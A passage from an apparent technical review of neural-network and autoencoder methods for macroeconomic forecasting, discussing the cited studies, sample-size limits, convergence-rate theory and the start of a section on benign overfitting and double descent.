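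Squared components gave better probability forecasts one quarter ahead, but squaring may have helped mainly by selecting useful series. An equation using the ordinary values of the five series most correlated with the squared factors had log predictive likelihoods 36 to 44 above the benchmark, nearly as good as the 46 to 48 from the factors themselves. Its point forecasts were much worse, with relative errors of 0.95 to 1.09.

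Testing an autoencoder without activation functions, trained for the same number of steps on the same batches, would have helped identify the source of the gain. If it also reached 0.81, the gain would come from incomplete training or from the way 30 overlapping factors interact with the priors. If it matched linear components, the gain would come from the tanh function.

### Recessions and the pandemic

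In Hauzenberger and colleagues' test, the autoencoder was ahead of the autoregression most of the time, but it lost ground during the global financial crisis and again in early 2015. Their conclusion that nonlinear compression is particularly useful in recessions fits squared components better than the autoencoder.

The pattern also appears when all the models are combined by dynamic model averaging. This method gives each model a weight that depends on its past probability forecasts, with a forecast from two years ago counting about half as much as the latest one. The autoencoder had most of the weight in normal times, but much of it shifted to squared and quadratic components in the financial crisis. Linear and kernel components received almost no weight at any time. Models with few factors also gained weight during the crisis, perhaps because a few squared factors concentrate the sharp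 movements of a recession.

The combined forecast is the strongest evidence that a forecaster could have had nearly the whole gain without knowing in advance which model would do best. The combination of all models, weighted only by past performance, had a relative error of 0.82 or 0.83 one month ahead and 0.79 one quarter ahead, compared with 0.81 and 0.79 for the best single models in the study's summary. A forecaster in 2002 had no reason to choose the set of factors that later did best, with 30 factors and one layer, from the 36 sets in the study. The combination avoided that choice, although the pool still had to include the successful models.

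The pandemic results cover January to August 2020. In March 2020, the autoencoder's probability forecasts improved on the benchmark in all four versions of the equation. The other methods did less well when the coefficients were constant. Letting the coefficients drift helped every method, and Hauzenberger and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that flexible models did well in the pandemic because their forecast distributions widened. A wider distribution gives a higher score when an extreme value occurs, even if the central forecast is no better. Eight months are too few to tell whether the autoencoder had also learned something about how inflation behaves in a crisis.

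### An autoencoder inside a dynamic factor model

A plain autoencoder treats each month as a separate example. Its inputs can include lags, but it doesn't model how a factor moves from one month to the next. It also needs a value for every series in every month, whereas real-time data have gaps because agencies publish some series weeks before others and report GDP only once a quarter.

The deep dynamic factor model of Andreini and colleagues adds the missing parts. Each factor follows a linear autoregression, and so does the component specific to each series. The estimation alternates between the network and these specific components:

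1. Use each series' autoregression to predict its specific component, and subtract the prediction from the data.
2. Add random noise with the same variance as the specific shocks, and train the autoencoder to recover the series from the noisy inputs.
3. Average the resulting factors over many draws of the noise.
4. Subtract the decoder's output from the data, and re-estimate the autoregressions on what remains.
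5. Repeat until the loss stops changing.

The noise makes the network less likely to memorise individual months, because the inputs differ slightly each time. The decoder stays fixed after training. If it is linear, the Kalman filter can update the factors whenever a new figure arrives, weighing the previous estimate against the new data according to how reliable each is. Training leaves missing values out of the loss, and an extra layer with fixed weights adds monthly factors up to quarterly figures.

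Andreini and colleagues first compared the deep model with a linear dynamic factor model on artificial data, with 10 or 100 series and 50 or 200 periods. They scored how well each model's estimated factors recovered the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the data were linear, the two models scored about the same with 100 series. The deep model scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower than the linear one in the hardest long-sample case, which had ten series and three very persistent factors.

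In the nonlinear simulations, the deep model scored 0.15 to 0.34 higher than the linear model. With one underlying factor f, 100 series and 200 periods, the deep model scored 0.91 to 0.96 and the linear model 0.65 to 0.76. But the deep model's ability to learn nonlinear relationships may explain little of this gap. Each artificial series was a weighted sum of f, f² and the sign of f, plus noise. A linear model can represent such data exactly by treating these three terms as separate factors, and both models extracted three factors.

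The scoring formula may explain the gap, because it regresses the true factors on the estimated ones without an intercept. The average of f² is positive, but a linear model fitted to standardised data produces factors that average zero, and these cannot reproduce a positive average however accurate they are. With the simulation's settings, this limits the linear model's score to about 0.77 when f has an autocorrelation of 0.5, and to about 0.69 when it has 0.9. The reported scores were 0.74 to 0.76 and 0.65 to 0.66. Unless Andreini and colleagues first subtracted the averages from the true factors, the linear model scored close to its maximum. This would also explain why the deep model's advantage was no smaller with 50 periods than with 200, which is odd for a neural network.

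Andreini and colleagues forecast US GDP with real-time versions of FRED-MD, including estimates for the current quarter before the official figure came out. They chose the network's settings by validation on past data. The deep model beat both an autoregression and the linear dynamic factor model, lowering the root mean squared error by up to about 14%. The linear model is a serious competitor because it also describes how factors evolve and handles missing data. However, the deep model also used noise injection and an intensive search over its settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the nonlinear encoder.

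### Factors tied to economic categories

The grouped sparse autoencoder of Luo and colleagues keeps its factors from mixing by giving each one an anchor group, a category of series that depends only on that factor. For example, if only the third factor feeds the price series, two versions of the network that reconstruct those series identically must have third factors that carry the same information about prices, so one version's third factor is a function of the other's.

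The function should also be one-to-one so that no information is lost, which requires an activation function that never maps two inputs to the same output. Luo and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number (10⁻¹⁶ in their case) instead of replacing them with zero. A multiplier this small makes the function in practice an ordinary ReLU, which does not meet their one-to-one requirement. They report that repeated training still recovered most factors after standardisation and changes of sign.

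The anchors make the factors easier to interpret. The five anchor groups were national accounts, the labour market, prices, interest rates, and money and credit. The price factor had correlations above 0.75 with all 15 series closest to it, while only one series had a correlation above 0.7 with the matching principal component. The fourth factor followed the Federal Reserve's main interest rate decisions, whereas its linear counterpart mixed labour market and price series. The factors are clearer partly because the forecaster decides in advance which category each one should represent.

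For the forecasting test, Luo and colleagues used 168 quarterly series. Their first estimation sample ran from 1965 to 1983, only 76 quarters, and grew by one quarter at a time until early 2023. They put the factors into a vector autoregression with the GDP deflator, the unemployment rate and the federal funds rate. This model forecasts each variable from past values of all of them. The coefficients were either fixed or allowed to drift over time. The table gives mean absolute errors relative to PCA with fixed coefficients.

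| Factors and coefficients | Deflator, 1 quarter | Deflator, 4 quarters | Unemployment, 1 quarter | Unemployment, 4 quarters | Funds rate, 1 quarter | Funds rate, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, fixed | 1.069 | 1.064 | 0.949 | 0.960 | 1.015 | 1.069 |
| Grouped sparse, fixed | 0.945 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| PCA, drifting | 0.821 | 0.708 | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.623 | 0.722 |
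| Plain autoencoder, drifting | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.667 | 0.791 |
| Grouped sparse without activation functions, drifting | 0.795 | 0.706 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.621 | 0.737 |
| Grouped sparse, drifting | 0.785 | 0.694 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.617 | 0.717 |

The drifting coefficients account for most of the gain. For the deflator four quarters ahead, the full model lowered the error by 31%, compared with 29% for PCA with drifting coefficients. Across all three variables and horizons of one to four quarters, drifting coefficients alone produced at least 83% of the full model's improvement. In three of the twelve cases, PCA with drifting coefficients was more accurate than the full model. The grouped sparse factors helped most with the deflator, where they lowered the error by a further 2% to 4%.

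Comparing the grouped sparse autoencoder with its linear version is a cleaner test of nonlinearity, because both have the same categories, anchors and priors. With drifting coefficients, the nonlinear version was more accurate in all twelve cases, but by only 0.2% to 2.7%. With fixed coefficients, the linear version was more accurate for the funds rate at every horizon. A linear relationship whose slope changes over fifty years can look nonlinear, and Luo and colleagues note that drifting coefficients partly reduce the neural network's contribution.

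### Whether other tests confirm the gain

Luo and colleagues also included the plain autoencoder for comparison, so the table provides an independent check on it. With fixed coefficients, the autoencoder was 6% to 9% less accurate than PCA for the deflator and 2% to 7% less accurate for the funds rate, but 4% to 6% more accurate for unemployment. With drifting coefficients, it lost its advantage for unemployment and was 7% to 12% less accurate than PCA for the funds rate.

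This negative result does not directly contradict the inflation study. Luo and colleagues used quarterly data, a different price index, three-layer encoders and only five factors. With five factors, Hauzenberger and colleagues also found almost no difference between the autoencoder and linear components. The two studies therefore agree where their settings are closest, but other researchers have not yet tested the strong result for 30 factors on other data.

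*Deep learning models for inflation forecasting* (Theoharidis, Guillén and Lopes, 2023) reports another favourable result on inflation. It used a variational autoencoder to compress 134 monthly US series from 1978 to 2019 into 57 variables. A second network then forecast inflation from twelve months of these variables. This network combined convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across different parts of the input, with long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which process the data in order and carry information forward from earlier steps.

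Theoharidis and colleagues report that this combination was more accurate and more consistent than several other methods, including ridge regression, random forests, Bayesian methods and a simpler neural network. They repeated the comparison with different training and test samples, so the result is less likely to depend on one favorable split. But their method differs from these competitors in its forecasting network as well as its compression, so the comparison does not show that the autoencoder produced the gain. Showing that would require putting 57 principal components through the same forecasting network. The compression was also mild. Each forecast still used 57 × 12 = 684 inputs, with about 340 months available for training. The second LSTM layer alone, with 100 units receiving 100 inputs, has 80,400 parameters.

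Autoencoders have a better record with stock returns, and Hauzenberger and colleagues cite several studies in which deep learning helped to predict them. Returns provide much more data than US inflation, which has only one new outcome a month. A model of returns can apply the same network to every firm, using inputs such as the firm's size and past returns, so 240 months of data on 3,000 firms provide 720,000 training examples. These are worth far fewer than 720,000 independent observations because firms share market-wide shocks, but the differences between firms within each month still add information.

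## Why neural networks need large samples

A few hundred months may be too few to train a neural network, depending on the shape of the relationship, the number of inputs and how much new information each month adds.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the target equals an unknown function f of the predictors x plus noise with variance σ². A forecaster uses T months of data to produce an estimate $\hat f$. The expected squared error of a new forecast has three parts:

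$$E\left[(y-\hat f(x))^2\right]=\underbrace{\left(E\hat f(x)-f(x)\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}.$$

No method can remove the noise. Bias and variance are defined over all the samples of T months that the economy might have produced. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the forecasts from many such samples, and variance measures how much the forecast changes from one sample to another.

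Suppose a single factor has values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target's average rises in a straight line by 2 across that range. The noise has a variance of 1, so the factor explains a quarter of the target's variance. A forecaster who does not know that the relationship is a straight line divides the range into equal cells and uses the target's past average in the factor's current cell as the forecast. The table leaves out the noise, which is the same in every row.

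| Cells | Squared bias | Variance, 240 months | Total, 240 months | Total, 2,400 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.004 | 0.338 | 0.334 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.009 |

With more cells, each average follows the line more closely but uses fewer months. Of the choices in the table, five cells are best with 240 months and ten with 2,400. A longer sample therefore makes any given method more precise and also lets the forecaster use a more flexible one.

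An ordinary regression line has no bias here and a variance of 2/240, or 0.008, so its error is a quarter of the error with five cells. If the relationship is instead V-shaped, with the same variance as before, the best line is flat and its squared bias is 0.33 however long the sample is. With 240 months of data, using eight cells reduces the total error to 0.05. A more flexible model reduces the total error when the squared bias it removes is larger than the variance it adds.

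Adding neurons, layers or training steps to a neural network has the same effect as adding cells. The network can fit finer patterns in the data, including patterns that are only noise. The variance does not always keep rising as the model grows. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* shows that the variance of linear models can fall again once they have more parameters than observations.

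### How the data requirement grows with the number of inputs

If the range of each input is cut in half, one input gives two cells, five inputs give 32 and a hundred give more than 10³⁰. A window of 240 months averages seven or eight months per cell with five inputs, but leaves almost every cell empty with a hundred. To forecast in an empty cell, a method has to assume something about how the target depends on the inputs there.

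The same reasoning gives a rate. Let the cells have sides of length w in d dimensions, so that each holds about $Tw^d$ months. The variance of a cell's average is then proportional to $1/(Tw^d)$. If the function has a bounded slope, the squared bias is proportional to $w^2$. The total is smallest when the two are of similar size, which requires w to shrink like $T^{-1/(2+d)}$, and the error then falls like $T^{-2/(2+d)}$. If the slope itself changes gradually, the forecaster can fit a sloping plane in each cell, which reduces the squared bias to the order of $w^4$. For a function with smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has, the general result is

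$$T^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}.$$

Charles Stone showed in 1982 that this is the best possible rate over all functions of smoothness s when the observations are independent. The next table shows the results for s = 2. "Error" means squared bias plus variance, excluding the noise.

| Model | Data needed to halve the error | Error left after a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed number of coefficients | 2 times | 10% |
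| Smooth function of 1 input | 2.4 times | 16% |
| 5 inputs | 4.8 times | 36% |
| 10 inputs | 11 times | 52% |
| 20 inputs | 64 times | 68% |
| 100 inputs | 67 million times | 92% |

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, notes that even the huge samples common in neural network applications are far too small to make up for such slow rates. Large machine learning systems also improve slowly in practice. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, cite experiments in which the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent near 0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

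Stone's limit applies to the hardest function of a given smoothness, and an actual economic relationship may be much easier to learn. The rate also omits a constant, so it cannot predict the error with 240 months of data. The limit holds for every method, including kernel ridge regression, so it does not by itself show that neural networks need more data than other flexible methods.

A network could still do worse than the limit. In *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018) could prove only the slower rate $T^{-s/(s+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, for the standard fully connected design, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. At that rate, with five inputs and s = 2, halving the error would take 11 times the data instead of 4.8. They reached Stone's rate only with a special design that they called rather artificial. Brown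 (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data*, has since proved that fully connected networks also reach Stone's rate, again apart from logarithmic factors, so the gap came from the mathematics available at the time.

### When the function is built from simple parts

The case for neural networks is that many relationships with a hundred inputs are simpler than the worst case. Suppose inflation is a nonlinear function of economic slack and financial conditions, each of which is a weighted sum of many series. The full function has over a hundred inputs, but its nonlinear part has only two.

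Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep networks can exploit such a structure. He considered functions built in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, where every piece depends on at most t variables. If every piece has smoothness s of at least 1, the error falls like $T^{-2s/(2s+t)}$ apart from logarithmic factors, with t in place of d. In the inflation example, where s = 2 and t = 2, halving the error takes 2.8 times the data. The weighted sums don't slow the rate despite their many inputs, because they are perfectly smooth. If each of a hundred series instead has its own curve and the target is the sum of the curves, t is 1 and halving the error takes 2.4 times the data.

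The forecaster does not have to know which series belong together, which is an advantage over some other flexible methods. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that wavelet series, which approximate a function as a sum of many small waves of fixed shapes, cannot exploit this structure, so they still converge at the slow rate.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The observations must be independent, the noise must be normal, and most of the network's weights must be zero. Training must also come close to the lowest loss possible within the permitted class of networks. In the example with a separate curve for each series, the number of nonzero weights should grow in proportion to $T^{1/5}\ln T$, an expression that equals about 16 at 240 months. The autoencoder of Hauzenberger and colleagues had about 76,000 parameters, although the proportionality constant is unknown and may be large.

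Even when these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees almost nothing with 240 monthly observations. The bound for a sum of curves is a constant times $T^{-4/5}(\ln T)^3$. With the constant set to 1, the bound is 2.05 at this sample size, about twice the variance of a standardised target, and it falls to 0.1 only with more than 200,000 observations. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that the logarithms are an artefact of the proof, so the true error may be far smaller. But he also writes that deep learning is known to beat other methods only in large samples, and suggests that large constants may cancel the fast rate in small samples.

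Those constants can also grow with the number of inputs, polynomially or even exponentially, as Fan and Gu (2022) point out in *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression*. A fast rate for a fixed number of inputs can therefore be of little use in a wide panel. Fan and Gu solve this problem by assuming that the panel follows the usual linear factor model and that the target is an unknown function of the factors and perhaps of a few individual series.

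One method first takes weighted averages of the series, using weights fixed in advance, and then trains a network on those averages. The error depends on the number of factors and the structure of the function being estimated, and a large number of series adds little to the error. A small fraction of the data is enough to choose the weights, and the forecaster does not need to know the exact number of factors.

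Fan and Gu also tested whether the network should learn the averaging weights itself, along with the rest of the function. They found, in both theory and simulations, that this joint training does worse. Their result supports using linear factors in a nonlinear forecasting equation more than it supports nonlinear compression, because their method works only if linear averages recover the factors.

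An autoencoder is an intermediate case. Each month gives it a value to reconstruct for every series, while a forecasting network has only one outcome to learn from. If the true factors were known, the decoder could be learned by regressing each series on r inputs. For s = 2, halving the worst-case error would then take 4.8 times the data with five factors and about 360 times with thirty. These figures understate the difficulty because in practice the encoder must also find the factors. The strongest autoencoder result uses thirty factors, so theory gives very little assurance of accuracy in that setting.

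### Whether the theorems cover monthly data

Schmidt-Hieber, Farrell and colleagues, and Fan and Gu all assume independent observations. Later theorems replace independence with mixing, which requires the influence of the past to fade. Under exponential mixing, knowing everything up to this month changes the probabilities of events k months later by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ck}$ for some positive c.

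The convergence rates for independent data mostly hold for dependent data too. *A general framework for deep learning* (2025) derives the same optimal rates under several forms of mixing, for smooth functions and for functions built from simple parts. Brown's theorem also covers dependent data and allows unbounded inputs, such as lagged values of the target. *Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to series whose dependence fades more slowly than exponentially.

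Most of these theorems describe a network whose loss is at or near the minimum, which ordinary training may not find. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, study networks that gradient descent can train in a reasonable number of steps. They prove that these networks achieve nearly Stone's rate for exponentially mixing data. If the predictors lie exactly on a low-dimensional curved surface, the rate depends on the dimension of the surface instead of the number of predictors.

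A macroeconomic panel doesn't meet this last condition. Its factors have few dimensions, but each series also has its own noise, which scatters the months in every direction around the surface. In FRED-MD, eight linear factors explained only about half the variation. Kohler and colleagues write that, for functions built from simple parts, nobody knows whether networks trained by gradient descent can reach the fast rate unless the network or the number of training steps grows exponentially with the sample size, even when the data are independent.

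Their proof also builds on work on networks whose inner weights stay close to their random starting values, so that training mainly adjusts the output layer. Such a network resembles ridge regression on a large set of random features. The best guarantee for a trainable network on dependent data therefore comes from a network that behaves much like a kernel method and learns few features.

### How much information a month adds

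Serial correlation can leave the rate unchanged and still make a given sample much less informative. The simplest case is estimating a mean. Suppose a series has a correlation of ρ between neighbouring months, ρ² between months two apart, and so on. In a long sample, the variance of its average is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

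An average over T(1−ρ)/(1+ρ) independent months would have the same variance, so that number is the effective sample size. For 240 months, it is about 129 when ρ = 0.3 and about 13 when ρ = 0.9. Even 800 months, roughly the full length of FRED-MD, have an effective sample size of only 42 when ρ = 0.9.

These figures overstate the loss for many forecasting regressions. The precision of a regression coefficient depends on how strongly the product of the predictor and the forecast error is correlated over time. If one-month-ahead errors are unpredictable, these products are uncorrelated even when the predictor is very persistent, and the 240 months provide roughly as much information as 240 independent observations.

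At longer horizons, the outcomes overlap. Growth over the twelve months from January shares eleven months with growth over the twelve months from February. Suppose the errors are sums of twelve independent monthly shocks, and the predictor is independent of the errors and has autocorrelation ρ = 0.9. Then 240 months give about as much information about the coefficient as 29 independent observations. This affects both linear and nonlinear models, but it does more harm to models with more parameters to estimate. That is a problem for nonlinear factors, since Kutateladze found the gains from kernel factors at horizons of six months or more.

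Persistence also makes the sample cover a factor's range unevenly. A persistent factor stays high for years and then low for years, so it may reach some values in only one or two episodes. A linear model fitted to the other months can still forecast at those values, but a flexible method that learns the shape of the relationship locally depends on those few episodes.

### Few recessions, high noise and changing relationships

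Economists expect nonlinear behaviour mainly in recessions and financial crises, which are rare. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, identifies three in the 240 months from 1980 to 1999, lasting 30 months in total, and two in the next 240 months. It identifies none in the 120 months from July 2009 to June 2019, so a model trained on that window would have had no data from a recession when the pandemic began.

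Thirty months from three recessions give less information about how recessions work than thirty months from separate recessions would. Suppose a forecaster uses them to estimate the typical response of inflation to tighter credit in a recession. Each month's response differs from the typical one by a part shared by the whole recession, with variance 0.25, and a part specific to the month, with variance 1. If the three recessions are equally long, the variance of the average is 0.25/3 + 1/30, or 0.117. About 11 months from separate recessions would give the same precision. Longer recessions would help little, because the first term stays at 0.083 until another recession occurs.

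Fen and Undavia (2022), in *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data*, were short of data when they designed a test of neural networks for US GDP. They wanted one recession in the validation period, which they used to choose the network's settings, and another in the test period. Starting the validation period early enough to include the 2001 recession would have left too little training data, so they split the Great Recession between the validation and test periods. The validation period took up twenty quarters, and data used to choose settings are often unavailable for training.

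High noise has much the same effect as a short sample. In the cell example, the variance depends on σ²/T, so doubling the noise variance is equivalent to halving the number of months. Noise also makes a failed forecast hard to interpret, because a flexible model may do badly even when there is a lot to predict.

Chen and colleagues turned this point into a bound. They write $R^2_{OOS}$ for the share of variance that a model predicts out of sample, and $R^2_*$ for the share that someone who knew the true function could predict. They proved that, in large samples and under certain conditions,

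$$R^2_*\ \geq\ \frac{R^2_{OOS}+L}{1+L},$$

where L depends only on the predictors and the method, and tends to grow with the number of parameters per observation. For the earlier least-squares example with 128 series and 240 months, L is 128/111, or 1.15. The series explained 30% of the target, but the regression's error was 1.5 times the target's variance, so $R^2_{OOS}$ was about −0.5. Putting these numbers into the bound gives back the 30%.

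For US stock market returns, Chen and colleagues found a negative $R^2_{OOS}$ but a bound of at least 20%, compared with the 1–2% that the best models achieve in monthly forecasts. For the part of the Treasury bill rate that its own previous value did not predict, the bound was 10%, which their best nonlinear model reached. A poor result from a neural network is therefore weak evidence that the economy is linear. But forecasters cannot use predictability that they cannot detect in a short sample. The bound also assumes independent noise, so it does not apply to long-horizon forecasts with overlapping errors.

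Waiting for more data doesn't fully solve these problems, because relationships between economic variables change. Economists still debate, for instance, whether the link between unemployment and inflation has weakened. Brown's theorem allows the distribution of the data to change over time, but it assumes one fixed function from inputs to target. If that function has changed, data from older months add bias.

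A change in the relationship being estimated does more harm to a flexible model. Suppose the relationship changed halfway through a 240-month window, the noise variance is 1, and keeping the older half adds 0.05 to the squared bias. For a regression with three coefficients, dropping the older half reduces the total error, because the variance rises only from about 0.013 to 0.025. With thirty coefficients, the variance would rise from 0.125 to 0.25, so keeping the older data gives a smaller error despite the bias.

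Fen and Undavia found some evidence that old data are less useful. They estimated a structural model of the economy on 27 countries, then estimated it again without data from before 1995. This removed 140 to 190 quarters for the United States and fewer for Japan and New Zealand, but the US forecasts were at least as good. They call these results somewhat mixed.

### What happens when the sample grows

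In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) tested the argument directly by giving simple and flexible methods more and more data to forecast each series from its own past values. They were responding to a 2018 comparison by Makridakis and colleagues, in which simple statistical methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series, none with more than 144 observations.

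Cerqueira and colleagues took 90 longer series from several fields and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained ten methods on the first 18 observations, forecast the next one, added that observation to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. The five statistical methods, such as exponential smoothing, did better up to about 144 observations, which agrees with the earlier study. With more data, the five machine learning methods overtook them. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine learning methods caught up with the statistical methods but did not overtake them.

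This experiment supports the general point but provides little evidence about neural networks, because it did not include any. One of the five machine learning methods was a penalised linear regression. The crossing point is an average over series of different frequencies, so 150 months may not always be enough.

Fen and Undavia trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the quarters in order, first on US data alone and then on data from 50 countries. The network had about 17,000 parameters and forecast GDP growth from past growth, consumption and unemployment. The table gives root mean squared errors for US GDP from late 2008 to early 2020. For the automated search in the table, which tries many machine learning models and keeps the best, the 50-country data raised the number of observations from 211 to 2,581. One of the two linear autoregressions uses two past values of growth, and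 the other uses four past values of all three variables.

| Model | 1 quarter, US data | 1 quarter, pooled data | 5 quarters, US data | 5 quarters, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, growth only | 2.53 | 2.57 | 3.13 | 2.72 |
| Autoregression, three variables | 2.99 | 2.37 | 3.08 | 2.63 |
| Recurrent network | 3.46 | 2.35 | 3.30 | 2.60 |
| Automated search | 2.41 | 1.97 | 2.92 | 2.61 |
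| Linear factor model | 2.24 | – | 2.86 | – |

With US data alone, the network had the largest error at both horizons. Pooling cut its error by 32% one quarter ahead but did not improve the smallest model's forecasts. Across all five horizons, the network's error fell by about 23% on average, compared with 12% for the linear models, which indicates that the large network had too little data before pooling.

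But the extra data did not reveal much nonlinearity. The pooled network was at most about 2% more accurate than the pooled three-variable autoregression at any horizon. That linear model had also overfitted the US data, because it has thirteen coefficients per equation. The linear factor model, which used only US data but drew on 248 series instead of three, beat the pooled network one quarter ahead. The automated search did much better at that horizon, for which it had chosen boosted decision trees rather than a neural network.

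The test covers 46 quarters and one major recession, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The 2,581 observations also contain less information than 2,581 independent ones would, because countries share global booms and slumps.

Networks can do well with less data when they have few inputs. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) cut the training sample from 2,964 days to 1,000 and compared networks with a benchmark linear regression of a stock's volatility on its averages over the past day, week and month. With the smaller sample and the same three inputs, networks with one hidden layer had mean squared errors 0.84 to 0.87 times the benchmark's when forecasting one day ahead. The ratio was about 0.90 for networks with four layers, which had more flexibility than they could use. Ridge regression reached 0.87, so most of the gain over the benchmark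 did not require nonlinearity. A thousand days is still several times as many observations as a typical macroeconomic window, and volatility is much easier to predict than inflation.

*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains networks on large numbers of simulated series, each with only 16, 32 or 64 observations, and compares their forecasts with those of models estimated by maximum likelihood, a standard method. With enough simulated series, the networks forecast more accurately in most cases. They needed more training series when the series were longer and when the simulated process had three parameters instead of one. A network can therefore forecast a very short series well if it has learned from many similar ones. However, only simulation provides unlimited similar series, and the US economy may not behave like the simulated process.

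*Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks* (Paranhos, 2021) reports the main counterexample using ordinary macroeconomic data. Paranhos forecast US inflation with 128 FRED-MD series, and her networks beat an autoregression, a factor model and a model with a drifting trend, mainly at long horizons. Most were significantly more accurate two years ahead. The networks that used the wider panel also tracked inflation well during and after the Great Recession, which she thinks may be a sign of nonlinearity.

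The best network at long horizons was an LSTM, which compresses the panel into a few common components and uses the same weights for every month. An ordinary network has separate weights for each lag. With 128 series, 48 lags and one hidden layer of 16 neurons, it has 98,337 parameters. An LSTM layer with 16 units has 9,280, regardless of the number of lags. Paranhos attributes part of the LSTM's success to having fewer parameters, along with its ability to use older information. Her result shows that a network can forecast well from one country's history, and is consistent with the view that restrictions on the network matter more when the time series is short.

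A neural network therefore needs a large sample if it must learn an unrestricted function of a hundred series from one country's history, particularly if the function is nonlinear mainly in recessions. The case for a large sample is much weaker when the network is small or heavily penalised and takes a few linear factors as inputs. Kernel methods face the same worst-case limit, but they are simpler to fit, so a forecaster with 240 months of data has fewer opportunities to make mistakes with them.

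## Forecasting with more parameters than observations

Factor models, penalties and small networks all keep the number of freely estimated parameters well below the number of observations. Large neural networks can have more parameters than observations and still predict well. In experiments, deep networks fitted an image training set perfectly, including its wrong labels, and still classified new images fairly well. Motivated by these results, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) ask in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when a linear regression can do the same. Economists have since applied the idea to macroeconomic panels and stock returns. If it works there, forecasters with short samples might do better with more parameters instead of fewer.

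### Choosing among perfect fits

Suppose the data consist of one month, in which two predictors both equal 1 and the target equals 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. The minimum-norm solution is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, here (1, 1). For a panel X with more series than months, it is

$$\hat\beta=X'(XX')^{-1}y.$$

Ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm solution as its penalty falls to zero, so many papers call this solution "ridgeless" regression. T months of data determine only T combinations of the N coefficients, and the minimum-norm solution sets the other combinations to zero. This biases the coefficients but keeps them small.

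### The peak and the second fall

The next table shows the expected squared error of a new forecast after 120 independent months of normally distributed data. The target has a variance of 1, of which at least 0.7 is unpredictable. In the first case, the predictors are unrelated, have equal variances, and together explain 30% of the target however many there are. In the second case, a single factor explains 30% of the target, and every series is half factor and half independent noise.

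| Number of predictors | Unrelated predictors | One shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 108 | 7.57 | 7.60 |
| 132 | 8.36 | 8.37 |
| 240 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| 1,200 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 12,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

For unrelated predictors, the error beyond the peak is

$$0.7\left(1+\frac{T}{N-T-1}\right)+0.3\left(1-\frac{T}{N}\right),$$

where the second term is the squared bias. The error is worst when N is close to T. At that point only one set of coefficients fits the data, and it must reproduce all the noise, however large the coefficients have to be. With many more predictors there are many perfect fits, and the smallest of them has modest coefficients. Statisticians call this pattern double descent, because the error falls once in small models and again beyond the peak.

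How far the error falls the second time depends on the predictors. With unrelated predictors it ends at 1.00, the error from always predicting the target's average, because the coefficients have become too small to affect the forecast. With a shared factor it ends close to 0.7, the lowest error possible. Only the shared-factor case is benign overfitting, in which a model fits the past perfectly and still forecasts almost as well as the noise allows. Even then the extra series are unnecessary, because a regression on the first principal component of just 60 such series would also have an error of about 0.71.

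### A few strong components and many weak ones

Bartlett and colleagues proved which panels allow benign overfitting. Their conditions concern the variances of the panel's principal components:

1. The total variance must be small compared with T times the variance of the strongest component.
2. The number of strong components must be small compared with T.
3. The remaining components must be weak, similar in size and far more numerous than T.

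The regression can fit past data perfectly without harming its forecasts because the strong components contain the useful information and the weak ones absorb the noise. Each past month has its own pattern of series-specific shocks, which the regression uses to fit the noise in that month's outcome. That pattern is unlikely to recur, so the coefficients that fit the noise hardly affect new forecasts.

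The weak components should have similar variances because a few larger ones would absorb most of the noise and carry it into every forecast. Bartlett and colleagues measure this with an effective number of weak components, which is the square of their summed variances divided by the sum of their squared variances. A hundred components with equal variances count as 100, but they count as fewer than nine if one has a variance of 50 and the other 99 have a variance of 1.

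Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo apply these conditions to economic panels in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*. They show that a factor structure satisfies the first two conditions in a wide enough panel, because the variance of a common factor's component grows with the number of series while the variances of the other components stay bounded. The third condition also requires that the series-specific variances are not too unequal and that the series-specific parts are at most weakly correlated. The original theorem assumes independent observations, so for serially correlated data the paper relies on later work by Nakakita and Imaizumi, which requires the components to have broadly similar persistence.

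### Why existing panels are too narrow

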